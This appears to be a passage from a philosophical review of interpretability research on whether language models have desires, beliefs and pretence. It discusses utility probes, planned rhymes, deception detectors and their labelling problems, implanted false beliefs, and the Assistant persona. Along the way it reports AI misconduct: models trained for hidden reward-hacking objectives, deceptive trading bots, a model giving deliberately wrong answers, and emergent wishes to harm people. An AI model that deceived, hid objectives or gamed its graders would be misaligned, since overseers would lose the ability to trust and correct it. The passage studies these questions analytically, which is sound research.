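Directions from untrained probes also diverted the agent sometimes, at rates that varied greatly between probes. The gap between trained and untrained probes is still large enough to show that the agent uses these representations to choose its moves.

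Whenever the intervention succeeded, the agent still got the boxes onto the targets. The intervention changed how the agent pursued its aim, not the aim itself, so the states it altered are more like intentions than desires. They might even be beliefs, because adding "never" to the short route could have made the agent believe those squares were blocked, which would also send it the long way round. Researchers could test this by training another probe to detect walls and checking whether the intervention changes its readings.

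Bush and colleagues did not look for a state that means "get the boxes onto the targets", and there may not be one. The agent had the same aim in every game, so nothing in training favoured a state that could represent a different one. Similarly, a thermostat built to keep a room permanently at 20 degrees needs no dial or stored number, because its aim is built into its wiring. A network with only one aim may have that aim entirely in its weights. Researchers who examine its activations would then find its plans and its information about the world but not its desire.

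Systems whose aims vary are therefore a more promising place to look for desires. A language model can translate a letter for one user and write a poem for the next, so something in its activations must differ between the two tasks.

### Tasks and planned rhymes

The philosopher Iwan Williams considers two candidates for such states in "Intention-like representations in language models?". One is the function vector. If a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, a model can often do the same with a new word. Researchers identify the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, that contribute most to success at the task. They average each head's output over many prompts for that task and add up the averages:

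function vector = sum over heads of (average output of the head)

The result is meant to capture what all the prompts have in common, and it leads the model to perform the task.

The other candidate comes from research on how models write rhyming couplets. Researchers replaced parts of a model with simpler components that had nearly the same inputs and outputs, then traced which features influenced which. They found that features for a line's last word were active before the model had written the line.

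Williams compares both candidates with five features of human intentions, drawn largely from Bratman. According to Friedman and Duede, he finds that both can have abstract contents and plausibly have the function of making something happen. They can also concern outcomes at least ten tokens away. They fit less well with the idea that an intention commits a person to something and becomes part of her wider plans. A model that has settled on ending a line with "hat" may also write the line so that "cat" would fit, and the word it did not choose affects what it writes. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

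Friedman and Duede reply that people also often choose a way of doing something partly because it leaves them a good alternative if things go wrong, so the influence of "cat" does not show a lack of commitment. This defence is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the model returned to the alternative only when there was a reason to, because someone still undecided between two words would also write a line that suited both.

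Neither a function vector nor a planned rhyme is clearly a desire. On Ward's account of directive representations, a state must help to produce an outcome without depending on any one behaviour, and a function vector seems to call up a single procedure. A planned rhyme comes closer to meeting this condition, because the model has to write a line that leads up to the word, and different words need different lines. But the model presumably plans the word only because it is writing a couplet, just as a cook who intends to chop onions may only want soup. The state that made the model write a couplet would be a better candidate for a desire.

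Even that state might be part of a supposition or a pretence. A model writing a villain's speech also plans its words, and may represent the villain's aims to do so.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something more lasting. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is:

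P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a preference cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

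Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's activations while it processed a description of a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted the models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

Like a truth probe, a utility probe may have found something that only correlates with its target, such as how good people generally consider an outcome to be. Representing how people rate outcomes would be a belief about their values, and a model could use it to answer the question without wanting anything. This would also explain why larger models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models became similar because they had learned from overlapping text, which would also teach them the same facts about what people value.

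Some of the results are harder to explain this way. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would express either preference, and GPT-4o might deny valuing lives differently by nationality if asked directly.

However, small differences in utility can produce large rates of exchange. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a and b are constants fitted to the model's choices. If a is the same for two countries, the number of lives in the first that are worth one life in the second is:

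exchange rate = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

With a = 0.3, a difference of only 0.69 between b₂ and b₁ gives a rate of ten to one.

The same study gives a further reason not to treat a coherent set of utilities as a set of desires. The team had Llama 3.3 simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and other political entities, and fitted utilities to each. Llama 3.3 does not have all of those politicians' desires. The utilities fitted to the assistant's answers may also describe a character rather than the model's own desires, since the assistant is itself a character that the model has learned to produce.

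### Preferences that change with the task

If the fitted utilities measure lasting desires, they should stay much the same when the model does a different kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences changed little when they varied details such as the wording, the language and the labels on the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They compared the choices five models made as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script with the choices the models made without any such task.

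Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the order within more subjective categories varied considerably, and the median change in exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one country as worth two in another when writing a news article, a change of that size would make it worth almost five in a different task. When a = 0.3 in the formula for exchange rates, changing b₂ − b₁ by only 0.27 has this effect, so the order of preferences can be fairly stable even when the rates change this much.

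In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and question, and found significant differences in 37% of cases. The effect was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and weakest in the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't look like a fault that disappears as models become more capable.

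Trhlik and colleagues conclude that these preferences depend partly on the context in which researchers measure them, so a model's answers in one setting may not hold in another. This does not show that the model's desires change, because a ghostwriter would also make different choices in a school essay and a Reddit post while her own preferences stayed the same. We can ask the ghostwriter what she prefers when she has finished work, but it is less clear how to ask a model. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking a model without giving it a task produced a distinct pattern, not an average of those from the other settings, so we can't assume that these answers reveal the model's own preferences.

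### Preferring an outcome without working for it

Forced choices mainly provide evidence of one of the tendencies that make up a desire, the tendency to judge one outcome better than another. They don't show whether the model would act to bring that outcome about.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the earlier method with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They then asked each model to write an essay, a summary of a grant proposal or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a text from Chinese. They told the model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other models judged which piece of work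 was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is consistent with chance. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Offering a preferred outcome also did no better than offering none.

The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a strong appeal for effort to the prompt, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Work from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time. When the prompt said that the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of the time against work from prompts that named no sponsor. So the judges could detect differences in quality, and statements about the consequences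 could affect that quality.

On the simplest theory of desire, these results count against treating the fitted utilities as desires. A wine judge can rank wines consistently without wanting to drink any of them, and the models may likewise have ranked outcomes without wanting them. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the difference between ranking and wanting could also matter morally, because on one view a being can be harmed only if it has desires that can be satisfied.

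The models may still have had desires that the experiment could not reveal. Desires affect action only in combination with beliefs, and a model might not have believed that there was a sponsor, or might have believed that extra effort would make no difference to its chance of winning. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones involved saving lives, and a person who would rather save more lives than fewer might work equally hard for either. But this does not explain why offering nothing worked just as well.

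The drop in quality for harmful causes is not clear evidence of a desire either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, but a weaker form of refusal might still have made the work worse. A model could respond to signs of harm in this way without aiming to prevent the harm.

Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising someone to donate to a cause is closer to saying the cause is good than to working for it. The fitted utilities therefore seem to predict what models recommend better than how hard they work.

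None of this tests the internal directions that Mazeika and colleagues found with probes. A researcher could strengthen the direction for one outcome and see what else changed. If the model only rated that outcome more highly, the direction would be part of an evaluation. If the model also worked harder for the outcome, and chose different means when the obvious ones were unavailable, we would have much better reason to call the direction a desire.

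### Learning what is rewarded and learning to pursue it

Giving a model a belief first and a related desire later might be the best way to tell the two apart. Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model roughly this way for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first used documents to teach it that the systems that grade language models reward certain kinds of output, then trained it further to pursue those outputs.

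Suppose, for example, that the documents say graders reward answers that contain a proverb. After the first stage, the model may believe this without acting on it, as a teacher may know which phrases impress examiners without using them. After the second stage, the model fills its answers with proverbs. It should still have the belief, so a tool that detected only the content "graders reward proverbs" might give the same reading at both stages. The words "reward" and "bias", which the Jacobian lens found in a model trained to exploit its graders, would also be consistent with either stage.

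The change in behaviour does not establish whether the model wants high grades, wants to use proverbs for their own sake, or has a habit of using them that serves no aim. The table shows how two further tests could distinguish these possibilities.

| After the second stage | The model has to search a file to find a suitable proverb | The model learns that graders now penalise proverbs |
|---|---|---|
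| It has only a habit | It does without a proverb | It keeps using proverbs |
| It wants to use proverbs | It searches the file | It keeps using proverbs |
| It wants high grades | It searches the file | It stops using proverbs |

The second test works only if the model believes what it is told about the graders. A model that suspected a trick might stop using proverbs for another reason.

Researchers could then compare the model's activations on the same prompts before and after the second stage. A direction that appeared only afterwards would be a candidate for the desire, although it might just be part of the habit. To test this, they could add the direction to the earlier version of the model, which has the belief but does not act on it. If that version only began to use proverbs, the direction might do no more than produce proverbs. But if it began to do whatever it believed graders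 reward, including things that were not part of the second stage, the direction would be working as a desire for reward. Changing the belief should then change what the model does, so if researchers convinced it that graders prefer rhymes, it should start to rhyme.

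## Can pretence be told from sincere belief?

A woman tells a language model that she has just unlocked her office door, and a little later the model writes "the door is locked". If it is writing a line for the jailer in a play she asked for, it is pretending openly. If it wants to keep her out of the office, it is pretending in order to mislead her, which is deception. If she asked what the night guard thinks, and he went home before she unlocked the door, the model is reporting his belief and isn't pretending. In all three cases, the model may represent the real door as unlocked throughout.

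Interpretability researchers have had most success with cases like the guard's, where a model represents somebody else's belief.

### What somebody else believes

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true, but Noor would reject it if she did not see the swap. The researchers trained some linear probes to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and others to predict whether Noor would agree with it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) had already used probes in this way, but only on models of a single size, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct.

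The probes for what was true in the story were soon right almost every time, reaching 95% even in the smallest network, with 70 million parameters. The probes for Noor's beliefs were less accurate, at about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and about 60% for a Pythia model of similar size, both old models. Their accuracy rose with model size, and further training as an assistant improved it by up to 29% in the smaller models. With shuffled labels, the probes did no better than chance, so their success was not just due to having many adjustable weights. But some changes to the prompt lowered their accuracy even though they did not change the story's meaning.

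Bortoletto and colleagues present this as a study of how models represent their own beliefs and other people's. But the milk swap is fictional, so the first set of probes shows at most what a model takes to be true in the story. Those probes already worked in the first few layers, where a network has done little processing, and they may have relied on simple cues such as which milk the story mentioned last. Noor's beliefs became readable only in the middle layers, as we would expect if the network had to combine what happened with what she saw.

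*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct computes what a character believes, a process that probes do not explain. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model correctly identified what a character believed 95.7% of the time when neither could see what the other was doing, and 99% of the time when the story stated who could see whom.

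They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for the second character, container and drink together. A question about what Carla believes the cup contains gives the model the same character and container marks. It looks back to where that pair occurs in the story and retrieves the mark for the second drink, which it uses to retrieve the word "coffee".

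To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with activations for the same words from a version of the story that told the two events in the opposite order. This changed the marks, and the model then tended to answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

When neither character can see the other, the model could use the same procedure to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", so the mechanism may not be specific to belief. Stories in which Bob can watch Carla are a better test, because the model has to combine what Bob saw with what he did. Prakash and colleagues found that in these stories the model creates an additional mark for who can see whom, and uses it to retrieve information about the character being watched.

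In Fodor's terms, both studies are about content. The sentence "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" describes Noor's attitude, not the model's. The model might believe, suppose or pretend that the sentence is true. A probe that read Noor's beliefs perfectly could give the same reading whether she was a character in a story or a real barista whose mistake the model was reporting to a customer. The model would probably be supposing in the first case and believing in the second.

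The results could still help to explain role-play. If a user asked the model to play Noor, it would need to represent her beliefs to write her lines. Researchers could train a probe on stories about Noor and then apply it while the model speaks as her. If the probe still worked, that would suggest that a model uses the same representation to play a character as to describe one.

### Labelling a lie

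The usual proposal for detecting deception is to train a probe on examples labelled as honest or deceptive, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) did. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test whether such detectors work. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must already have decided what the model believes and wants.

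Some misleading behaviour involves no attempt to make anyone believe something false. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't keeping track of what the owner believes. Similarly, researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and such a model may be following a reflex without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that reflexes and planned lies look alike inside a network, so a detector might catch one and miss the other.

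Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to identify. In one prompt from MASK, a 2025 set of tests by Ren and colleagues, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK counts this reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation, since it seemed to be writing fiction.

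Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often answered that an AI safety researcher would. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have made the model suspicious. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. This is better evidence of pretence, because we would expect a pretence to end when somebody calls it off.

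When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity, though strong evidence against it sometimes worked. When they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, the effect did not last in the same way. They conclude that the original prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

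This use of the test is sensible but not conclusive. The word "pretend" implies a game that the model may stop playing, whereas "You are Qwen" might work as a standing instruction to keep up the identity. A loyal employee who had agreed to use a false name would also keep using it until someone gave her a good reason to stop.

The difference matters when researchers score a lie detector. Suppose the detector gives no warning while Gemini claims to be Qwen. It is right if Gemini believes the claim, but it has missed a lie if Gemini is lying. In the secret agent's case, a warning could be a success or a false alarm. Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate therefore depend on what researchers first decide the model believed.

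Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, among others, have used a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on inside information and then has to explain itself to its boss. Here too, the bot may be deceiving its boss without the model deceiving anyone. A high detection rate in this scenario would be evidence that the detector can recognise a lie told in character. This might be useful, but it would also be a disadvantage if the detector flagged the model's output whenever a novelist asked for a dishonest villain.

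Researchers can avoid having to identify an intention to deceive by looking for lies in general. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, counts a model as lying if it states something it believes to be false. It includes lies about different things and with different motives, so researchers can test whether a detector works on new kinds of lies. Smith and colleagues value this variety, but point out that the definition still depends on what the model believes.

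An early version of a test by Kretschmar and colleagues shows that motives are also hard to identify. The user asked a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help him make a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to frustrate his plan. A model trying to fool him would have no reason to tell him so. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still replying with a letter as instructed, or it may have wanted to deceive him and been bad at it. The researchers have since changed the test.

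Models sometimes state an intention to deceive in their written reasoning, and Smith and colleagues accept that these cases are fairly clear. However, a detector trained on them might learn only to recognise talk of deception, and miss a model that had not written down its plan. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent can be caught doing something that contradicts what it says. But if a model contradicts itself in conversation, it isn't obvious which statement it believes.

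Detectors trained on simple cases may also work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they object that nobody could currently confirm it. This matters if a company has to decide whether to stop using a model because a detector has raised an alarm.

The objection holds even if beliefs are not hidden inner facts. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in attributing a belief when it helps to predict behaviour. They say we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out its belief from what it does. With language models we are often unsure of both the desire and the belief, a difficulty interpretationists face in general. But a tester can assume one belief while checking another, as with circular definitions of belief, so labels can be useful without being certain. A researcher could report separate scores for cases where the model drops the story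 when invited to and cases where it doesn't.

### Believing a fact or reciting it

If researchers could give a model a false belief, they would know what it believed before they tested a detector. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to state the falsehood in the most convincing system prompt they could find. The second was to edit the weights directly, using a newer method related to the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

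The 24 facts ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense. A typical one was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was at the nonsensical end.

A model that only recited the claim about cakes might not use it when a question didn't mention baking temperatures. So the researchers asked, for example, for a program to control an oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models that had learned the falsehood from a prompt or from documents usually relied on it, except in some of the most implausible cases, while models with edited weights mostly did not.

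The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer according to what they really believed. They also asked the models to find the mistakes in a text that contained the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim. The models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, though they kept the most implausible claims less reliably. Encouraging a similarly trained model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer made almost no difference.

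If a model keeps making a claim when challenged, that is not by itself a good sign that it believes the claim. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, and being told that one's training contained an error is evidence. A prompted model that gives up its claim may have been pretending, but it may also have believed the prompt and then believed the correction. A model that repeats a claim whatever anybody says might just have a strong habit. The results on oven programs and maintenance budgets are better evidence against mere recital, since a habit of saying "450" would not explain them. Together, the two kinds of test make a fairly good case that document training can produce something that works like belief.

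A model trained to accept a false claim does not always treat it consistently. One model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks more like acceptance for certain purposes, or a fragmented belief, than an ordinary belief.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on the models' activations, using general knowledge, and applied it to the false facts and the facts they had replaced. For most facts, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had learned the falsehood from documents or only from a prompt. The probe therefore gave the same result for claims the models defended and claims they abandoned. If the prompted models were only playing along, the probe could not distinguish this from belief.

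A more demanding probe did detect a difference. The team implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe classified the false facts as false, except for the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. These exceptions included all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before.

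Slocum and colleagues warn that a false fact can look different inside a model without the model disbelieving it, so a monitor can't take such a difference as proof of pretence. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that features for hypothetical situations pushed the probe towards classifying a statement as false, while features for normality pushed it towards true. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been responding to their tone. The features for hypothetical situations matter more here, because they suggest that the model may have represented some of the implanted facts the way it represents suppositions.

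Smith and colleagues also point out that researchers have to check whether the training worked with much the same tests they would use on any other model, so they cannot simply take the trained belief as known. The training still has the advantage of letting them choose the belief's content and compare the same model before and after. Cooney found that activation probes do much worse on models trained to have hidden beliefs, but how much this counts against the probes depends on how well the training worked.

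### The network and the character

When an AI assistant says that cakes bake at 450 °F, the belief might belong to the network or to the character the network produces. Murray Shanahan and colleagues discussed the role-play view in 2023, which holds that a chatbot's side of a conversation is a part the network plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop a version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel.

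Researchers who trained a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked found that it also began to express wishes to harm people. Training on essentially the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about its writer. Someone who adds flaws without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is only being helpful. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in a school play. Since the code was essentially the same, the networks must have been sensitive to the difference in the request, but the experiment doesn't show that they represented the requested code as pretence.

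Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything lies behind the Assistant character. On one view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them, so everything the Assistant says is a kind of pretence. Supporters of this view picture the network as a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and only the characters have goals. Between these views are two other possibilities: the Assistant might be a part played by another human-like character, or the network might have a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks.

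They also give an example of how a network could make a false denial without any character lying. Suppose a network can produce two characters, Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to produce a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, and Bob truthfully says he doesn't know. A detector that compared each statement with the speaker's beliefs would catch Alice but not Bob, though the user would be equally misinformed in both cases.

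One of their experiments suggests that some of the Assistant's attitudes affect the network more widely. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the network continue in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its training as an assistant, the network typically gave each result a probability of about 50% across many versions of this test.

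The Assistant was not speaking, so its preference apparently influenced the network's prediction about a coin. This counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. But the network may have come to share the preference, or learned to produce stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the result decides between these explanations.

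Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character in the activations. They asked three models 240 questions while the models played each of 275 roles, such as a bard or a reviewer, and also while they answered as themselves. The axis is the difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average activations over the roles)

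They then told the models to play roles such as debugger or economist. Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still identified themselves as AI systems. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen 3 32B called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, or said that it had been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made networks that had not yet been trained as assistants describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This supports the claim that later training builds the Assistant largely out of characters that the network could already produce.

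Models also moved along the axis without steering. They stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Someone can take up and drop a role this quickly, but a real change of belief should usually outlast a change of subject. Lampinen and colleagues found similarly quick reversals in truth readings when a model argued both sides of a debate.

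To keep a model near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for how far its activations h extend along the axis v:

h becomes h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has a length of 1, τ is 5 and h·v is 2, this adds 3v, which raises h·v to 5. If h·v is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying this to several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a dangerous character, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

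This makes the axis useful for safety. It indicates how much the model resembles its usual character, but it doesn't measure pretence, because it doesn't show whether anything behind the character conflicts with what the character says. An Assistant that lied while remaining calm and professional could stay at the normal end of the axis, and so could a network that was only playing the Assistant. A model that says it was born in São Paulo might be pretending, or might have lost track of being an AI system. Lu and colleagues could investigate this by stopping the steering partway through a conversation and asking the model about what it had said, though the earlier replies would still be in its context.

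An experiment with implanted facts could help establish whether a belief belongs to the network or to the character. Slocum and colleagues used documents that presented their claims as facts about the world. A researcher could instead train a model only on the Assistant's replies, so that the Assistant always says cakes bake at 450 °F. The table shows how hot the oven should be in three tests.

| Test | The network believes the claim | Only the Assistant believes it | The Assistant is lying |
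|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant advises a user | 450 °F | 450 °F | 450 °F |
| The Assistant controls an oven and wants the cake to turn out well | 450 °F | 450 °F | 350 °F |
| The network continues an ordinary recipe with no Assistant in it | 450 °F | 350 °F | 350 °F |

The last test might mislead, because the coin experiment shows that the Assistant's habits can affect text in other voices. The researcher could also ask for a story in which an experienced baker corrects the Assistant. If the baker reliably gave the right temperature, the network would still have the information, and the mistake would be the Assistant's. She could then look for a representation of the right temperature while the Assistant was giving the wrong one, and test whether steering the model away from the Assistant made it answer correctly.

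A belief held only by the Assistant would still matter, because an Assistant that controls an oven can burn a real cake, which a character in a novel cannot do. For a functionalist, a state that responds to evidence and guides real actions has the role of a belief, whether we attribute it to the network or to a character. But if the belief is only the Assistant's, correcting it might leave the network's other characters unchanged, and testing only the Assistant would not reveal what those characters might do.

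### The theories of pretence

The results fit parts of all three theories of pretence. In Nichols and Stich's theory, pretence has its own box but uses the same code as belief. This would explain why a standard truth probe gave the same reading for prompted and trained claims, and why a more demanding probe could still separate them. Bortoletto and colleagues' results also show that one set of activations can encode both what is in the pitcher and what Noor thinks is in it, so a network can represent two versions of the same situation separately.

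But their theory also requires an accurate version that the pretender can act on during the game, as the father does when the telephone rings. The prompted models had not lost the truth, since they could often recover it when challenged. But before the challenge, the standard probe classified the original facts as false, so it gave no evidence that the accurate version was active. The prompts were also meant to convince the models, so the models may not have been pretending. A clearer test would be to ask a model to pretend that cakes bake at 450 °F and then, without ending the game, give it a real oven to set.

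Leslie's theory predicts that a system uses one concept of pretending both for itself and for other people. Marks and colleagues report such overlap for some traits. Features for sycophancy and secrecy are active when a model processes text about people who show these traits, and strengthening the features makes the Assistant show the same traits. Testing pretence this way would require a feature for pretending. The Assistant Axis can't serve as one, because it separates one character from the others without representing any of them as pretended.

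Langland-Hassan's theory is the closest to the operating-system view. It explains pretence by ordinary beliefs about what would happen if something were so, and a network that predicts what the Assistant would say next has something like those beliefs. But Langland-Hassan's pretender also wants to play the game, and on the operating-system view the network wants nothing. So when the network wrote the jailer's lines or the Assistant's, it would only be predicting what they would say, not pretending. Any pretence would have to be the Assistant's, as when the Assistant agrees to play a jailer.
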